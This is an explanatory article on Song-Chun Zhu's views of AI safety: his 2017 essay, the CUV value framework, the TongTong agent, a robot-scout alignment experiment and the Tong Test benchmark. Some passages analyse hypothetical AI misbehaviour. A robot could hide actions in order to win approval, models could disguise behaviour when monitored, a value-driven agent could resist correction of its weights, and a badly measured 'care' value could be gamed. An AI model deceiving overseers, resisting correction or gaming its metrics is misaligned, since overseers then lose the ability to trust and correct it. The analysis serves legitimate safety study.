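# Song-Chun Zhu on AI risk, safety and governance

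## Zhu's starting point in his 2017 essay on artificial intelligence

Song-Chun Zhu (朱松纯) is a Chinese computer scientist and the director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), a state-backed research institute. His original field is computer vision, the study of how machines interpret images. In *AI: The Era of Big Integration*, Zhu writes that he received his first degree from the University of Science and Technology of China in 1991 and his doctorate from Harvard in 1996, then held posts at Brown, Stanford and Ohio State before moving in 2002 to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he became professor of statistics and computer science. His doctoral adviser was David Mumford, a Fields Medal winner who had left pure mathematics to look for a mathematics of intelligence. According to BIGAI's 2026 brochure *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards general artificial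 intelligence"), Zhu returned to China in September 2020, after 28 years in the United States, to set up the institute. He also holds chairs at Peking University and Tsinghua University and is a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a national advisory body whose members submit policy proposals.

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, names the Beijing municipal government and the Ministry of Science and Technology as the founding backers of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes BIGAI as the only Chinese laboratory that openly makes artificial general intelligence (AGI) its sole mission. BIGAI has premises for a staff of 1,000.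 AGI usually means AI that can handle an open-ended range of tasks, but Zhu also requires that the system set its own tasks and act from values.

Zhu also differs from most of the field on method. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn to predict and produce language by training on very large amounts of text. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) notes that many people regard such models as a path to general intelligence, or as the only one. CSET reports that BIGAI has chosen not to build very large models of this kind and works from what Zhu calls "small data, big task".

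Three more terms recur below. A value function is a mathematical rule that scores states or outcomes by how much an agent wants them. Value alignment means making an AI system's goals and values agree with those of the people it serves. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass harm, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

### The essay and its English version

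Zhu set out his position in autumn 2017 in a Chinese-language essay of about forty thousand characters on the state of AI, its tasks, its architecture and its possible unification. The essay grew out of a lecture he gave that September at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He wrote it for graduate students, curious outsiders and journalists, because he thought that publicity and policy had advanced faster than understanding.

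*The Era of Big Integration* is the English version of the essay. It carries copyright dates of 2017 to 2020 and mentions the 2018 Turing Award, which puts it in 2019 or 2020, shortly before Zhu left UCLA. It makes the same argument, section by section, but leaves out most of the jokes and quarrels and changes some of the sentences about danger.

In the 2017 essay, Zhu complains that AI has split into separate disciplines (vision, language, cognition, robotics, machine learning, and game theory with ethics) and that outsiders mistake one fashionable technique, deep learning, for the whole field. He had watched the 2015 finals of a robotics contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, in which robots drove cars, opened doors and closed valves in a mock disaster zone. The performance impressed him until he learned that students were steering the robots from behind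 the scenes. He concluded that the robots lacked common sense about the physical and social world.

### The parrot and the crow

Zhu compares two birds of similar size to show what he wanted instead. A parrot can repeat a phrase after hearing it often enough, but it cannot connect the words with the things, people and causes they refer to. He puts the chatbots of the time in the same class, and in the English version his targets are assistants such as Siri and Alexa. He made this comparison five years before ChatGPT was released, so it is a judgement of those products and not evidence about later language models.

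Zhu's example, taken from a study by Nihei Yoshiaki and Higuchi Hiroyoshi, is a wild crow in a Japanese city. The crow has found a nut that it cannot crack, even by dropping it from a height several times. It then leaves the nut on a road, where a passing car crushes the shell, but fetching the food from the traffic could be fatal. The crow watches and notices that cars and pedestrians sometimes stop near an intersection. To use this, it has to work out how the traffic lights, the crossing, the pedestrian signal and the cars depend on one another. It settles on a wire directly above a crosswalk. It may have learned the pattern somewhere else, in which case it has applied its knowledge of causes in a new place. It drops the nut on the crosswalk, waits for a car to crush it, waits again for the pedestrian signal, and walks out to eat while the cars are stopped.

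Zhu draws three lessons from the crow. It is autonomous, since nobody set it the task or taught it the solution. It learned without millions of labelled examples, and it could not learn from fatal mistakes. Its brain also uses little power, which he puts at 0.1 to 0.2 watts, compared with 10 to 25 watts for a human brain. The crow therefore proves that a solution exists, but doesn't show how to engineer one.

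The claim about data is the weakest of these. Zhu's own account includes repeated failed drops and, in English, "some gentle trial and error" in the road, and he has no figure for how long the bird had been watching traffic. He also raises the objection that if natural selection shaped the crow's brain over an immense span of time, the bird did have big data behind it, and in the Chinese text he grants that this is reasonable. He answers by separating three timescales (evolution, the growth of culture over thousands of years, and the decades in which an individual learns) and noting that AI research usually deals only with the last. A designer would still have to supply whatever evolution supplied to the crow.

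Zhu calls the research programme that follows from the example "small data, big task". *小时浅谈人工智能*, a set of slides tracing his career, dates the idea to 2010, when he turned towards cognitive science and common-sense reasoning. In the opposite approach, "big data for small tasks", an engineer picks one task, such as face recognition, writes a scoring rule that gives plus one for a right answer and minus one for a wrong one, and fits a large network to labelled examples. The resulting network may work well, but it does not transfer to other tasks and cannot provide explanations for its answers. Zhu wants to shape the system with a great many tasks instead of a great many examples. He admits that nobody in psychology or cognitive science can say how many tasks drive a human being or how those tasks relate to one another, and he calls this a major obstacle.

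### Values as the source of tasks

Zhu's account of where all these tasks come from is the part of the essay that matters most for his later work. He holds that intelligence requires both a physical world, with its chains of cause and effect, and a set of inborn needs, such as food, safety and mating, which branch into countless smaller tasks. An animal acts because its value function, which evolution produced, ranks some states of the world above others. To build an artificial agent, a designer would specify what its body can do and a space of possible models of the world and of itself, including a value function. The agent should then find its own way to live, as the crow does.

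If an agent prefers outcome *a* to outcome *b*, its utility function *U* satisfies *U(a) > U(b)*. Zhu defines *U* over fluents, his term for conditions that can change, such as the temperature of a kettle, a person's hunger or the closeness of a friendship. Every action changes some fluents, and a purposeful action increases *U*. Differentiating *U* with respect to the fluents gives a field of forces that push the agent towards what it wants. This works only if the agent's preferences are consistent. If someone prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, no single function can describe their preferences, because *U(a)* would have to be greater than itself.

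A machine could recover such a function by watching people. Zhu put various chairs in his office and laboratory and recorded which ones his students chose. Two of his doctoral students, Yixin Zhu and Chenfanfu Jiang, then simulated human bodies in different sitting postures and computed the forces on the back, the head and other parts. They used these forces to estimate a curve for each body part, in which less pressure meant more value, that is, more comfort. In a second example, the machine watches someone fold clothes and treats each fold as a step up a hill with the neatly folded garment at the top. Once it has learned the shape of the hill, it can fold a garment it has not seen before.

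This is a small-scale form of value alignment, and Zhu was working on it before he had an institute to promote. But he chose easy cases. He set aside the possibility that the person being observed is pretending, and he considered only values that nearly everyone accepts, such as a tidy room, leaving out those on which people or societies disagree. People's behaviour shows whether they find a chair comfortable, but it is much less clear that it shows their views on privacy or fairness, and the experiments do not test this.

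The essay treats autonomy and agreement with human values as separate requirements, and the crow illustrates only autonomy. The bird studies drivers and pedestrians in order to use them, and it has its own values.

### Machines that share human norms

In the opening section of the Chinese text, Zhu writes that intelligent machines will perceive, decide, learn and cooperate on their own and will conform to human feelings, ethics and moral ideas. BIGAI's 2026 brochure states the goal of AGI in almost the same words. The English version turns the requirement to conform into an ability, with machines that "can adapt to" human preferences and even ethical principles.

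Zhu's account of how a machine would come to behave morally starts from the Chinese character 德, "virtue". He reads its old form as a picture in which a crossroads stands for a choice, a heart for the place where a person makes it, and the remaining part for ten eyes that look on. On this reading, morality means making a choice that others judge, much as a jury of ordinary people judges a defendant. A robot should therefore simulate an action before taking it, predict how people will respond, and go ahead only if they would respond well.

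To predict how the people around it will respond, the robot must know what they like and dislike. When a listener at the 2017 lecture asked how it could find out, Zhu replied that it would observe and test them, as spouses do with each other. Spouses, he said, quarrel less as their values converge, or else they separate. Zhu sees norms as temporary equilibria that a group reaches through competition and cooperation, and he says new technology, such as AI, can upset them.

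Zhu adds in English that philosophy students might recognise a version of Kant in this rule. The comparison is doubtful, because Kant's test is whether everyone could act on the same principle, regardless of other people's opinions, while Zhu's robot judges an action by whether the people around it would approve. Zhu himself notes that approval shifts with time and place, citing abortion and homosexuality in America and the remarriage of widows in China. A machine that followed his rule would take on the prejudices of whatever group it served, and would have no guidance where the onlookers disagreed.

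A harder problem is that the ability to model other minds, on which Zhu's whole scheme depends, also makes deception possible. His own examples of this ability involve deception: a bird that hides its food only when no rival is watching, an otter that conceals a fish from a fox and, in the Chinese text, a man who keeps several girlfriends from finding out about one another. A robot whose rule is to avoid doing whatever people would dislike can satisfy it equally well by making sure they do not find out. Zhu describes both uses of the skill within a few pages but does not connect them.

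### How much space danger receives

In the 59-page main text of his 2017 essay, Zhu discusses fear of AI only in parts of two paragraphs in the introduction and in one sentence in the section on language. His discussion of 德 is a reply to that sentence.

The introduction treats fears about AI as comedy. Zhu complains about a physicist who worked on black holes in the 1970s and never studied AI, yet regularly appears in the media to predict the end of humanity. He does not name the physicist, but the description fits Stephen Hawking. He then retells a radio programme about two Facebook computers that had supposedly invented a private language. According to the programme, a superintelligence was seconds from emerging when a terrified programmer pulled the plug. Zhu compares this to a game of Chinese whispers, in which a story becomes more distorted with each retelling until people frighten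 themselves. He briefly mentions that ordinary people are worried about their livelihoods and that even some researchers have become nervous, but he does not return to whether they are right. Among the uses of AI, he lists an army squad in which machines replace two of seven soldiers, without commenting on the risks.

In the language section, Zhu writes that people worry robots entering society may endanger human survival. He recalls a closed DARPA meeting where ethicists, cognitive scientists and AI researchers debated the question without reaching agreement, and where he told them that the ancient Chinese had already thought it through. His solution is the robot that consults the ten eyes. He does not consider a machine that outgrows human control, or one that someone deliberately uses to cause harm.

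Zhu mocks the competence of those who raise the alarm but offers no argument about whether advanced AI is dangerous. He writes in English that "we are close to our goal", provided that researchers choose the right problems, and he does not say that general intelligence is too far off to matter. When asked at the lecture when AI would be unified, he answered with two proverbs. One is about a mountain that looks near and kills the horse that gallops towards it, and the other is about something at the edge of the sky that is also right before one's eyes.

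By 2019 or 2020, Zhu had removed the physicist, the radio story and the worried workers from the text. The Chinese version describes a threat to human survival, but in English he writes that many people "are concerned about harmful effects on humans". He also no longer presents ancient wisdom as settling the question, writing only that it "has something to offer".

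## Why Zhu thinks a safe machine needs values that people can understand

Since founding BIGAI, Zhu has tried to meet the two requirements of his 2017 essay, autonomy and agreement with human values, with a single component: an internal value system that selects the machine's tasks and that people can inspect. His talks and interviews supply most of the argument for it:

1. A general agent must set its own tasks. Zhu states this premise. He told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 that true general intelligence goes beyond preset tasks and generates its own goals, according to Song Yajuan of Guangming Online (2026), in *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯：通用智能，必须先回答“何以为人”*.
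2. Only values can select those tasks. Zhu comes close to stating this. In CGTN's *Chinese philosophy aligns well with development of AI* (2023), he says that machines without needs do not know what to do. In the 2026 talk he said that large models have no motives of their own and so cannot answer the question "Why should I do this?"
3. What a general agent does without instructions therefore depends on its values. This step is a reconstruction, but it follows from the first two.
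4. People can control an agent better when they can see how it works. Zhu states this premise in a feature that BIGAI and Peking University sponsored in the journal *Science* in March 2025, reprinted as BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*.
5. A safe general agent therefore needs good values in a form that people can understand. This conclusion is a reconstruction. Zhu names understanding and transparency as safeguards, but his remark about explicit design concerns the agent's whole cognitive architecture and not its values in particular.

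Premise 1 is a definition rather than a finding. Anyone who uses the more common definition of AGI can reject it, because under that definition a general system could still wait for people to assign its tasks. Zhu's definition also requires conformity to human ethics, so an agent with bad values would not count as AGI, but excluding it from the definition would not make it less dangerous.

Premise 4 has support from outside Zhu's group. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) examines how a person could check that a robot's values match their own. Exact verification is impossible if the tester can only ask which action the robot would take in a given situation, because the robot might answer correctly and still act differently the next time that situation arises.

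Developers of large language models face a similar difficulty. 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) reports on an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who writes that developers grow modern AI more than they design it, and that no laboratory has solved the problem of monitoring and aligning it. Zhu intends his explicit architecture to avoid this problem. However, the same article recalls that many people thought machines would need a breakthrough in cognitive science to think as deeply as humans, and that adding computing power proved them wrong. Zhu would have to show that a system with readable values can compete with systems that lack them.

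### Cognitive architecture, potential functions and values

Zhu describes an agent by three components, which give the CUV framework its name. ICLR's *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of a talk he gave at a machine-learning conference in 2025, and the feature in *Science* define them as follows:

- *C* is the cognitive architecture, the processes by which the agent reasons, decides and learns.
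- *U* is a set of potential functions, which represent the agent's skills, meaning its ability to understand its environment and act in it.
- *V* is a hierarchical set of value functions, which supply its motivation.

An agent is then a point (*C*, *U*, *V*) in a joint space of all possible architectures, skills and values. Two agents can have the same skills and differ only in their values, and an agent moves through the space as it learns. Both texts define these ideas in words, without equations or a way to measure the distance between two agents.

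What the agent wants, which Zhu wrote as *U* in the 2017 essay, is now the business of *V*.

Zhu's example of such an agent is TongTong, a simulated girl who looks three or four years old and whom BIGAI presents as the world's first general agent. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* gives his account of how TongTong's world grew. It began as a tabletop with toys, which the agent learned to pick up, move and stack. BIGAI then added a room to move around in, an apartment with a washing machine, parents and grandparents, and later a younger brother called Tian Tian. Then came a kindergarten and later a town, where TongTong has to solve more abstract problems by going back and forth between people.

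A small example shows what *V* does. Suppose that TongTong is hungry, Tian Tian is crying and there are toys on the floor. *U* supplies an estimate of how far each possible task would satisfy each value, on a scale from 0 to 1. *V* supplies weights *w* that add up to 1, and *C* picks the task with the highest score:

score(task) = *w*(hunger) × gain in hunger + *w*(care) × gain in care + *w*(tidiness) × gain in tidiness

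The numbers below are illustrative, and a weighted sum is simpler than the hierarchy Zhu describes. The last two columns give the weights for hunger, care and tidiness, in that order.

| Task | Hunger | Care | Tidiness | Score with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat a snack | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | **0.45** | 0.18 |
| Comfort Tian Tian | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.24 | **0.48** |
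| Put the toys away | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

TongTong eats with the first set of weights and comforts its brother with the second, although its skills and surroundings are the same in both cases. If the weight on tidiness stays at 0.2, TongTong switches when the weight on hunger falls below about 0.38. Someone who could read the weights could predict the change before TongTong acted, which is the advantage Zhu claims for an explicit design.

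### Giving machines a heart

Zhu's slogan for this programme is 为机器立心, "giving machines a heart". The Chinese word *xin* (心) covers both heart and mind, and Zhu uses both senses. In the CGTN interview, he takes the idea of the heart as a value system from Wang Yangming (1472–1529) and the idea of the heart as a learning process from Zhu Xi (1130–1200). CGTN translates Zhu Xi's concept of *li* (理), the pattern or principle in things, as "texture". In a 2024 paper, Zhu still draws values from Wang, identifying them with *liangzhi*, Wang's term for an inborn knowledge of right and wrong, but he now traces the cognitive architecture to Chan Buddhism.

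*为机器立心* is also the title of a book by Zhu. Its companion, *为人文赋理*, uses mathematical models from AI to interpret Chinese thought. In an October 2026 essay for *People's Daily*, Zhu explains the framework behind the two books. *V* corresponds to *xin* and contains value judgements about oneself, other people, the group, the nation and humanity. *U* corresponds to *li* and contains the models of natural science and the ethical norms that social science studies.

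The two philosophers are an odd pair to combine, because Wang was a leading critic of Zhu Xi's orthodoxy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wang Yangming* explains. Wang is best known for the "unity of knowing and acting", which can be read as a denial that anyone can know what is right and fail to do it through weakness of will. The CUV framework allows this failure. If ethical norms belong to *U*, an agent can model them perfectly and still give them almost no weight in *V*. A machine also has no inborn knowledge of right and wrong, so its designers must supply that knowledge or find a way for the machine to acquire it.

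### An experiment with robot scouts

Zhu's group has tested part of the argument on people. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022), a *Science Robotics* paper with Zhu as a senior author, reports an experiment in which participants played a computer game with three simulated robot scouts. The scouts must find a safe path between opposite corners of a 20-by-20 grid. On the way they can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore the map or collect resources. A value function gives each of these four goals a percentage weight, totalling 100%. The researchers wrote seven such functions, most with one or two dominant goals. The player sees the function for the game, but the scouts do not.

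In each round, every scout proposes a route, and the player accepts or rejects each proposal. The scouts start with equal weights on all four goals and revise them using two assumptions. The first is that accepted routes probably fit the player's values better than rejected ones. If a player keeps rejecting detours to collect gold, for example, the scouts should lower the weight on resources. The second is that the player is trying to teach them, and so tends to choose the combination of answers that would bring their estimate closest to the player's true values. This lets the scouts also learn from the answers the player could have given but did not.

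The scouts can explain their proposals in return. Yuan and colleagues randomly divided 135 participants into three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposed routes. Another also saw a one-sentence reason, such as that a route was among the best for saving time. The third saw the reason and a fuller account of each route's expected benefits and drawbacks, and of how the scouts' estimates of the weights were changing. The scouts learned and planned by the same rules in all three groups.

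To measure alignment, the researchers compared the scouts' ranking of the four goals with the true ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The scouts scored 0.2 with no explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones, but the difference between the last two was not significant. Ignoring ties, this means the scouts put about 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs of goals in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The scouts' rules were the same throughout, so the improvement with explanations must have come from better answers by the players.

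Players also estimated what the scouts believed the weights to be. Those who saw only routes were no more accurate at the end of the game than at the start. Both groups that received explanations improved, and the group with full explanations was the most accurate.

The explanations did not change how much the players trusted the scouts. Yuan and colleagues suggest this may be because the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake. Consistent with that suggestion, *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) concludes that people in high-risk scenarios trust a robot more if it adapts its values to theirs.

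The experiment supports premise 4 on a small scale, since people who could see the scouts' reasoning understood them better and corrected them more effectively. It is much weaker evidence about general agents. The scouts knew the four possible goals in advance and had to learn only their weights, while a general agent would have to find out which goals matter. The players worked from values the researchers had assigned, so the study did not test whether a robot can learn what people themselves care about. The players also had no reason to mislead the scouts.

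The scouts had no values of their own, either. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) points out that Yuan and colleagues assume a single true reward function, which the human knows and the robot tries to learn. In the 2023 study, the human and the robot each have their own reward function. Like that robot, TongTong has values of its own. By Zhu's definition, the scouts had no "heart" because they learned to serve someone else's priorities, although Science and Technology Daily's *Fostering Robots' Value Alignment with Humans* (2022) described the experiment as inserting one into machines.

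### Later work on learning values

BIGAI has since applied this kind of learning to household robots. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* that a household robot should learn what people prefer and apply it in future situations, as well as complete tasks. They built a benchmark of everyday activities and a framework in which the robot must respect both a person's preferences and the physical limits of the situation. The work builds on robots equipped with large language models, which Zhu regards as lacking motives, and the preferences the robot learns are the user's, as in the scout game.

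A proposal from psychology is closer to Zhu's idea of an agent with its own motives. In a 2025 review, Jin Shaoxiong and Liu Chao of Beijing Normal University argue that existing alignment methods have many shortcomings and that designers should build psychological mechanisms, including motivation, into AI architecture. The review, funded in part by the State Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence, proposes a way to build such systems but does not test one.

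TongTong is the most direct attempt to build an agent with values of its own. In the *People's Daily* essay, Zhu writes that the agent has gone through three iterations in nearly two years and now has the mental level of a preschool child. He says its values have meanwhile moved from "I" to "we", as it first acted on its own values, then came to understand those of others, and finally formed collective ones. The essay gives no measurements of this change and does not explain how an observer could distinguish an agent that holds collective values from one that has learned to predict what a group expects.

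### A readable value can still be the wrong one

A value function that people can read may still be a bad one. In the example above, the designers might intend "care" to mean that Tian Tian feels better but calculate it from how much crying TongTong hears. Closing the bedroom door could then score 0.95 on care. With a weight of 0.6 on care, the total is 0.57, more than the 0.48 for comforting him. An inspector who read the weights would see only that the agent gives care a high weight, because the mistake is in how the function measures care. Such mistakes become harder to spot as values become more abstract than comfort or tidiness.

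In the ICLR abstract, Zhu promises to discuss how morality and social norms emerge from the CUV framework "as a solution to AGI safety". He does not expect designers to write out every value by hand. As one way this could work, the feature in *Science* suggests that an agent that can model other minds might follow the golden rule and treat others as it would want them to treat it. But that rule works best between beings with similar needs, so an agent that cannot feel pain or fear death could follow it faithfully and still treat people badly.

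Relying on emergence also weakens the case for readable values. If TongTong's values develop through life in a simulated town, its designers no longer choose them directly. The designers may be able to read the values that emerge, but they would still have to judge whether those are the values they wanted.

### Agents with goals of their own

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has raised a concern that bears directly on premise 1. ChinaTechNews' *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports his view that serious risk arises when a system has a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it to act. He described the real danger as "uncontrolled autonomy", meaning AI systems that pursue goals people did not choose. LawZero, the non-profit he founded, is studying systems that do not act as autonomous agents with their own objectives.

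Zhu's agent does not automatically meet Bengio's first condition, because its goals might be good. But it generates goals that nobody chose for it, so any serious error in *V* would produce a misaligned goal. Bengio would remove these independent goals, while Zhu treats them as part of intelligence. In a July 2026 speech, Zhu said that intelligence is subjective by nature and comes from within, with an internal value system behind it.

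Zhu came closest to an answer when he replied to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, on a panel at SafeAI 2023. Russell asked how humans could keep AGI agents in check. According to the BIGAI reprint, Zhu replied that people could "gradually loosen the capability and value space of agents". He compared this to robots, which engineers first confine to a cage and then give more permissions, and to self-driving cars, which now operate on specific roads. He said agents that had proved safe and controllable could have more freedom.

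This reply covers all three of Bengio's conditions. Limits on the value space restrict which goals the agent can form, limits on capability restrict what it can do to pursue them, and the cage restricts where it can act. The difficulty is deciding whether to open the cage. A November 2026 *Guangming Daily* essay on what kind of AGI society needs warns that models may strategically disguise their behaviour if they have information about whether they are being trained or monitored. Good behaviour inside the cage would then be poor evidence of good behaviour outside it. Bengio also expects that if capabilities keep growing and alignment remains unsolved, some systems will almost certainly be smart enough to get through people's defences.

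Zhu does not say so in these exchanges, but the best reply his framework allows is that inspectors could read *V* directly to look for goals the agent was hiding, rather than rely on its conduct. This would work only if the *V* they read actually drives the agent and continues to do so as the agent learns. Zhu himself writes in the *People's Daily* essay that future agents will form their own *U* and *V* systems, possibly more diverse than those of humans.

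People would also need to be able to change what they found. The *Guangming Daily* essay calls for capabilities that people can understand, constrain and correct when something goes wrong, and readability provides only the first of these. Suppose TongTong has the first set of weights in the example and its designers want to install the second. With the new weights, it would comfort its brother instead of eating. By its current weights, comforting him is worth only 0.24 and eating is worth 0.45, so an agent that judged the change by its current values would have a reason to resist it. The designers could add a value for accepting correction, but here it would have to be worth more than 0.21 to make up the difference, and a more capable agent with more at stake would need a larger one. They could instead build *C* so that people can edit *V* without the agent's agreement, but safety would then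 depend on that control as well as on the agent's values.

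## The Tong Test as a standard for capabilities and values

Zhu's group has also proposed judging an agent's values by giving it no instructions and watching what it does, which avoids having to read its value function. This is the most unusual part of the Tong Test, a test for general intelligence presented in *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) in the journal *Engineering*. *Tong* (通) is the first character of the Chinese word for "general". The paper, on which Zhu is the last author, describes a design and reports no results. According to BIGAI, a Chinese book on standards, ratings, testing and architecture for general AI followed in 2024. *TongTest*, a book in English by Zhu, Peng and two colleagues, covers similar ground and ends with a chapter on safety and governance.

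### What a general agent must be able to do

Peng and colleagues require five features:

- **Infinite tasks.** The agent can handle situations that nobody listed in advance.
- **Self-driven task generation.** A household agent should respond to a crying baby even if nobody trained it to, and should not hand sharp scissors to a small child who asks for them.
- **Value alignment.** The agent's values should agree with those of human society as a whole, rather than those of particular people or organisations.
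- **Causal understanding.** The agent knows which actions can bring about what it wants. A hungry monkey cannot jump two metres to reach a banana, so it climbs the tree.
- **Embodiment.** The agent acts through a body, which may be physical or simulated.

By January 2025 Zhu was naming only three features: unlimited tasks, finding tasks for oneself, and decisions driven by values. In *Song-Chun Zhu*, the journalist Yuan (2025) quotes Zhu describing the second as "seeing what needs to be done".

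Peng and colleagues defend the first requirement by asking whether 101 tasks would make a system general if 100 did not. They argue that one more task never makes the difference, so no finite number is enough. The same reasoning would prove that no number of grains makes a heap, so it does not show that generality requires infinitely many tasks. A better reason to avoid a fixed list is that developers can train a system to pass it. Zhu makes a similar point about large models when he says that getting many exam papers in advance does not give a person general ability.

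### How the platform generates tasks

A task is a change from one kind of situation to another. Peng and colleagues define it as a pair *T* = (*A*, *B*), in different notation, where *A* is the set of acceptable starting states and *B* is the set of target states. Each set has the form

{*s* | *f*₁(*s*) = *t*₁, …, *f*ₖ(*s*) = *t*ₖ}

Here *s* is a state of the simulated world, each *f* measures one feature of it, and each *t* is the value that feature must have. If the task is to fill a cup, *f*₁ could be the amount of water in it, with *t*₁ = 0 millilitres in *A* and 200 in *B*. The chairs can stand anywhere, because no *f* measures their position.

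Features can also be social, such as how likely another agent thinks it is that the cup is in the kitchen. A task can therefore consist of changing someone's beliefs, whether by informing or deceiving them, and the agent's values would have to rule out deception.

To generate tasks, the platform represents a scene as a graph of objects and their relations in space, time and causation, and attaches variables that can change, which Zhu called fluents in his 2017 essay. It then samples a starting state and a target state and builds a 3D scene to match. A room with 20 objects and 10 possible places for each has 10²⁰ layouts, so the number of possible tasks is practically endless. But moving a cup to the sink is almost the same exercise as moving it to the table, so the number of tasks is a poor measure of the test's breadth. Peng and colleagues accept that nobody can run infinitely many tasks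 and suggest a finite sample that combines different abilities and values.

BIGAI now runs its tests in TongSim, an open-source simulator with 115 indoor scenes. *TongSIM* (2025) presents it as a general platform for training and evaluating agents on tasks from basic navigation to social simulation with many agents.

### Six scales with five levels

The test has five scales for abilities (vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning) and one for values. Each scale has five levels. The ability levels draw on milestones in infant development, the judgement of AI experts and the way AI has developed. The value levels go from physiological and survival needs, through emotional and social values, to the values of a group. This order draws on psychological theories such as Maslow's hierarchy of needs.

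One task can involve several scales. In the paper's example, cleaning a table might require level 2 in vision and values and level 3 in motor skills and cognition. An agent's level on each scale is the highest at which it can complete a task, so its result is a list of six numbers.

Tasks that test values have no stated goal. In one, a cup stands too close to the edge of a table. If the agent moves it to a safer place unprompted, Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent values safety. But the agent could also prefer tidy tables, or its training could have included many such cups. A tester could check whether the agent is responding to tidiness by adding scenes in which the safe arrangement is the untidy one.

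Scoring an agent by the highest level it reaches suits abilities much better than values. An agent that solves a hard problem has shown that it has the ability to do so. But an agent that protects a child in nine scenes and endangers one in the tenth has still completed value tasks, even though the tenth scene matters most for safety. BIGAI's *General Testing* describes a later design that partly addresses this, with a value test that also examines whether an agent's behaviour stays stable when conditions change.

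### A table-setting task from start to score

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments*, carried out the main published evaluation. They tested 17 multimodal models, which process images as well as text, on eight activities from early childhood. Setting a table works as follows:

1. The model takes control of a simulated girl and receives an instruction to prepare the dining table for three people within three minutes.
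2. It receives three camera views and a text file that gives the name, colour, position and type of each object.
3. It replies with a short written reason and an action from a fixed menu, such as walking to the table.
4. The simulator carries out the action and returns new views. In the paper's illustration, the model notices three teacups in disorder and picks one up to rearrange it.
5. The cycle repeats until time runs out or the model declares that it has finished.

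Scores run from 0 to 100. BIGAI's public leaderboard, the *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System*, describes them as a measure of how often a model completes the tasks. GPT-5 did best at setting tables, scoring 28.68.

All eight activities begin with an instruction, so the evaluation does not test whether the models would choose their own tasks or what they would value if left alone, the two features that matter most to Zhu.

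### What the published results show

The table gives the scores of the model with the highest average, the model that was best at setting tables, and the model with the lowest average.

| Activity | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 48.00 | 36.00 | 6.00 |
| Selecting gifts | 68.06 | 69.06 | 6.80 |
| Building blocks | 10.00 | 3.75 | 0.00 |
| Jigsaw puzzle | 5.05 | 6.03 | 4.60 |
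| Understanding buttons | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0.00 |
| Setting tables | 26.68 | 28.68 | 4.67 |
| Tidying up rooms | 22.77 | 16.00 | 0.42 |
| Preparing baggage | 12.38 | 9.50 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | **24.53** | **21.54** | **2.81** |

Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's average comes from counting objects and selecting gifts. It averages about 13 on the other six activities. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such models are still substantially short of general intelligence. However, they attached standard perception and action modules without retraining the models, so some of the failures may come from an unfamiliar way of controlling a body. The results are also old, as the leaderboard still showed the same top five in late November 2026, after developers had released several newer generations of models.

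The gap is much smaller on another BIGAI benchmark, which generates tasks to suit a particular home. OpenAI's o3 scores 67.70 on it, and the human baseline is 74.74.

A third benchmark, NormAct, comes closer to testing values. It gives a model an ordinary goal in a setting where an unstated social norm also applies. According to BIGAI's *Specialized Testing*, models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 achieved the goal in 67.3% of cases but respected the norm in only 26.4%. When a separate program first pointed out the relevant norms, the share of plans that met both the goal and the norm rose from 24.2% to 46.7%. The researchers infer that the models knew the norms but often failed to apply them. This is a reason for caution about ValueBench, another part of BIGAI's test suite, which assesses models with psychological measurement scales, because a model could do well on such scales and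 still act badly in practice.

### The claim that TongTong performs like a child of five or six

None of these results include TongTong. BIGAI's 2026 brochure says the agent reached the level of a child of five or six after many comparative tests. Tencent's technology news service, introducing its July 2026 interview with Zhu, makes a narrower claim, that by the team's own measure some of TongTong's cognitive and behavioural abilities have reached that level. Beijing Municipal Government (2024) confirms only that TongTong had been evaluated with BIGAI's rating standard and test platform.

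An outsider would need scores for TongTong and for children of that age on the same tasks to check the claim. BIGAI lists direct comparisons with children as one of its test's strengths, but the leaderboards on its website show no score for TongTong, and the human baseline of 74.74 is listed without an age.

The test's website does not list any runs by outside laboratories either. All nine researchers who produced the household results work at BIGAI or Peking University. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, says in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* that standard tests are useful for systems in development but not definitive, because general intelligence is not defined as precisely as temperature or pressure.

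### Adoption by standards bodies

China has a practical reason to want its own tests. A speaker at the national AI standards committee said China had taken its testing methods from abroad, according to SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards.

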